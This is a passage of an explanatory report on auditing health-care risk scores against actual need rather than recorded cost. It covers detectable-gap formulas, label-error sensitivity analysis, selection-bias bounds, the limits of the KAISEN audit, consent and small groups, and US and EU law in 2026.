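A need-based evaluation should report at least four results:

- the average need of people at each score, in each group
- sensitivity for need in each group
- the need of people just above and just below the threshold, in each group
- the uncertainty of each figure, with the number of people in need behind it

The third item shows whether moving a place between groups would help a needier person. In the earlier example, a person at the threshold of $8,000 in predicted cost needed $10,000 of care in group A and $20,000 in group B. Moving a place from someone just above the threshold in A to someone just below it in B would give it to a person with about twice the need. A gap in sensitivity can't show this by itself. Few people have scores close to the threshold, so the evaluator may have to sample more heavily there.

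For the fourth item, Roy and colleagues calculate the smallest gap in sensitivity that an audit could reliably detect:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the assumed sensitivity, n is the number of people with the outcome in the smaller group, and 2.8 combines a 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With p at 30% and 100 people in need, the smallest detectable gap is 18 percentage points. Detecting a gap of five points would take about 1,300 people in need in each group, which means 13,000 people if one in ten is in need. (Estimating need from a sample, as in the example with 300 people, adds further uncertainty.)

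An audit can be badly misleading if it omits the smallest gap its data could reliably detect. In the simulated data that Roy and colleagues used, error rates differed between age groups by an average of 11 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases. This lack of significance offers little reassurance, because the data could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more.

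### How much label error would overturn the finding

Even if nobody can measure need, an evaluator can work out how wrong the records would have to be to change the conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis, which is unrelated to a score's sensitivity. Suppose an auditor treats high cost as the sign of need. Each group's records then show 80 people in need, and the score selects 75 of them. Assume that group A's records are complete but group B's miss some people in need.

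| People in group B with hidden need | Share of group B with a wrong label | Sensitivity for need in group B | Gap with group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 93.8% | 0 points |
| 10 | 1% | 83.3% | 10.4 points |
| 20 | 2% | 75.0% | 18.8 points |
| 50 | 5% | 57.7% | 36.1 points |

If the auditor regards a gap of ten points as unfair, errors in 1% of group B's labels would be enough to overturn a finding of fairness. Because need is rare, ten people are 1% of the group but 11% of those in need. The auditor then has to judge whether an error of that size is plausible. In the earlier diabetes example, records missed that one disease in 29 of every 1,000 uninsured adults.

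Fawkes and colleagues developed a general version of this calculation. The auditor sets a limit on the share of labels that may be wrong. An algorithm then finds the smallest and largest values the fairness measure could have in any population consistent with the data and that limit. The auditor raises the limit step by step until the range is too wide to be useful. The method can also allow for people missing from the data. In one test on US census data about income, they allowed for errors in up to 5% of labels and for up to 5% of the population being missing. Under those limits, the gap in error rates could have been as large as is mathematically possible.

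That is a worst case, and the true gap may be much smaller. Further assumptions narrow the range, but they can also create false confidence. For COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending, Fawkes and colleagues assumed in one analysis that everyone recorded as reoffending really had, so the only errors were unrecorded offences. When they also assumed that recording errors depended only on a person's group and true behaviour, they could calculate the rate of missed cases exactly. The equivalent assumption in health care, that barriers to care leave need unrecorded at random within each group, is rarely realistic. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that the auditor can see which added assumptions most affect the result.

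Across 14 standard data sets, demographic parity was the measure least affected by label errors, as expected, since it doesn't use the label.

### Bounds for people missing from a study

Even with accurate labels, a model may perform worse among people who were not in the study. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, propose an upper bound on how much worse. They cite a widely criticised sepsis warning system that was trained on data from only three health systems before hospitals across the United States adopted it.

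As a simplified example, suppose a study finds that a score misses 10% of people in need who have a car and 40% of those who don't. In the study, 90% of people in need have a car, so the overall miss rate is 13%. If a census shows that only 70% of people in need in the wider population have a car, reweighting gives a miss rate of 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%, or 19%.

But disability may also affect who joins the study, and the evaluator may not know how many disabled people in the population have cars. The method then calculates a worst case. If the score misses 20% of disabled people with cars and 60% of those without, the calculation uses those two rates for everyone. The true miss rate in the population should be no higher than 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60%, or 32%.

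Liu, Wang and Altman tested their bound on simulated data, on records from a large US research programme and on hospital records from Boston, and found it reasonably close to the true error. The bound requires less information than most alternatives, because the evaluator needs full population data on only some of the characteristics that affect participation, and averages and variances for the rest. But it requires every kind of person in the population to appear in the study, and people whom no clinic has seen may break that condition. The bound also measures error against the recorded outcome, so if the label is cost, it limits the error in predicting cost rather than need.

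### What current audits test

KAISEN is an example of a thorough modern audit that doesn't test for need. It covers 16 prediction tasks and 15 ways of grouping patients, including by race, sex, age, insurance, transport, housing and language. It checks discrimination, calibration and error rates, looks for causes, tries corrections and monitors the model over time, but every step uses the outcome recorded in the data. Roy and colleagues tested the framework only on simulated patients and make no claim about real ones.

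The most relevant step is meant to determine whether a gap comes from the model or from the labels. One check alters the features that might stand in for group membership and measures how much the predictions change. The other measures how far predictions and recorded outcomes disagree within a group. Together they identified the cause correctly in all 144 controlled cases. But when Roy and colleagues applied the first check to the wrong features in 48 cases where the model caused the gap, it never identified the cause. In 36 of those cases it reported no material disparity, and nothing in the output revealed the mistake.

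The second check could also miss biased cost labels. The simulated label errors were random flips, which a model can't predict, so predictions and records disagreed more. But a model can learn the errors that access barriers produce, so its predictions may agree closely with the records even when the records are wrong.

Roy and colleagues suggest that comparing the rates at which a model flags each group can reveal that it uses cost as a proxy for need. At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, this comparison would have wrongly indicated a bias against white patients, because the algorithm selected Black patients at 1.6 times the rate of white patients.

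The framework's corrections have the same limitation. Choosing a separate threshold for each insurance group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 test runs, from 51 percentage points to 22 on average. In the population of 2,000, however, error rates measured against cost were already equal, so this correction would have changed nothing. KAISEN's wide choice of groups and its attention to detectable gaps would still be useful in an evaluation that measured need.

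### Cost, consent and small groups

The sample size depends mostly on the precision required and hardly at all on the size of the population. Assessing 600 people is out of proportion for a programme with 150 places, but a health system with 200,000 patients and similar rates of need could use the same 600 assessments, or 0.3% of its patients. It could reduce the number of full assessments by starting with a short questionnaire, then examining everyone whose answers suggest a problem and a small random sample of the rest.

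A vendor could also pay for one evaluation and share the results with its customers. That would help small hospitals, but Liu and colleagues warn that performance can vary widely even between apparently similar places, so buyers can't rely on the figures vendors report. Access barriers also vary from place to place. Runquist proposes a tiered approach to governance for small health systems and those that mainly serve poorer patients, which seems more realistic than expecting all of them to run surveys.

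The 600 assessments would find about 49 people in need who had no place in the programme. Their care would be a further cost, which budgets may omit. Recording their need and then leaving them without help would be hard to defend, so the health system should set aside money for their care before the assessments start.

Consent is a harder problem, because people who distrust doctors may avoid both care and the evaluation. Suppose only 200 of the 300 people in each sample agree to take part, and the evaluator finds 5 in need in group A and 27 in group B. Even if none of the 100 people who declined in group B were in need, 22 of the 100 who declined in group A would have to be in need for the two samples to have equal need. That is almost nine times the rate among group A's participants. At any lower rate, group B would still have more people in need. More likely, distrust keeps needier people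 away in group B, in which case the study understates the gap. Pressing people to take part would be wrong and might deepen the distrust. Home visits, evening appointments and payment are better ways to raise participation.

Comparing broad racial groups can hide problems, because these groups combine people with very different access to care and health records often lack race or record it wrongly. Grouping people by barriers to care, such as travel time, insurance or years since their last visit, is often more informative and easier to act on. Comparisons by race are still needed, because discrimination may affect even people who live near a clinic and have good insurance.

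An evaluation may be inconclusive when groups are small. With 30 people assessed in each group instead of 300, the example would yield about one person in need in group A and four in group B, a difference that chance could easily produce. In KAISEN's simulations, the largest gap, 70 points, was between groups defined by both race and insurance. But the smallest of these groups had so few people with the outcome that the formula gave a smallest detectable gap of 102 points, more than the maximum possible gap of 100. An evaluator can sample small groups more heavily or combine several years of data. If that isn't enough, the report should state that there were too few data to determine whether the score treats the group fairly.

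### The law in late 2026

American law forbids discrimination through risk scores but doesn't clearly require anyone to check them against need. The main rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers health programmes that receive federal money. According to *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the regulation, these programmes must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support patient care decisions. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

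The rule on decision tools was still in force in 2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the rule on decision tools among the affected provisions.

A hospital's duty to identify a tool depends on the model's inputs, but the fault in a cost score is in its label. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it under this rule. The duty wouldn't cover a cost model that left out age, sex and the other listed traits, although its label would be just as biased. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that model. DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, notes that the rule doesn't directly address implicit bias, which the firm considers responsible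 for much of the bias in medical AI.

Protection has also weakened under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had regulations under Title VI that covered practices with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. In July 2026 it removed liability for effects alone, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. This matters for cost scores because nobody seems to have intended the harm they cause. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) points out that individuals already had no right to sue over such effects under Title VI after a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so they had depended on the government to act. The change is limited to Title VI, but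 Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from that law, and courts may have to decide how far the change affects Section 1557.

The department also removed a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race in order to reach groups they were not adequately serving. This makes it riskier to set aside places by race or to use a different threshold for each racial group. Measuring need by race is different because it does not allocate anything. A health system that found a gap could respond by choosing a better label and ranking everyone on the same scale. But a hospital that found a gap and did nothing might have created evidence against itself, so cautious lawyers have a reason to advise against measuring need by race.

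The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating the label. It classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care, so the Act would probably cover a public health service's score for allocating care managers. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure, and to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A developer who used cost to represent need would have to state that assumption. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
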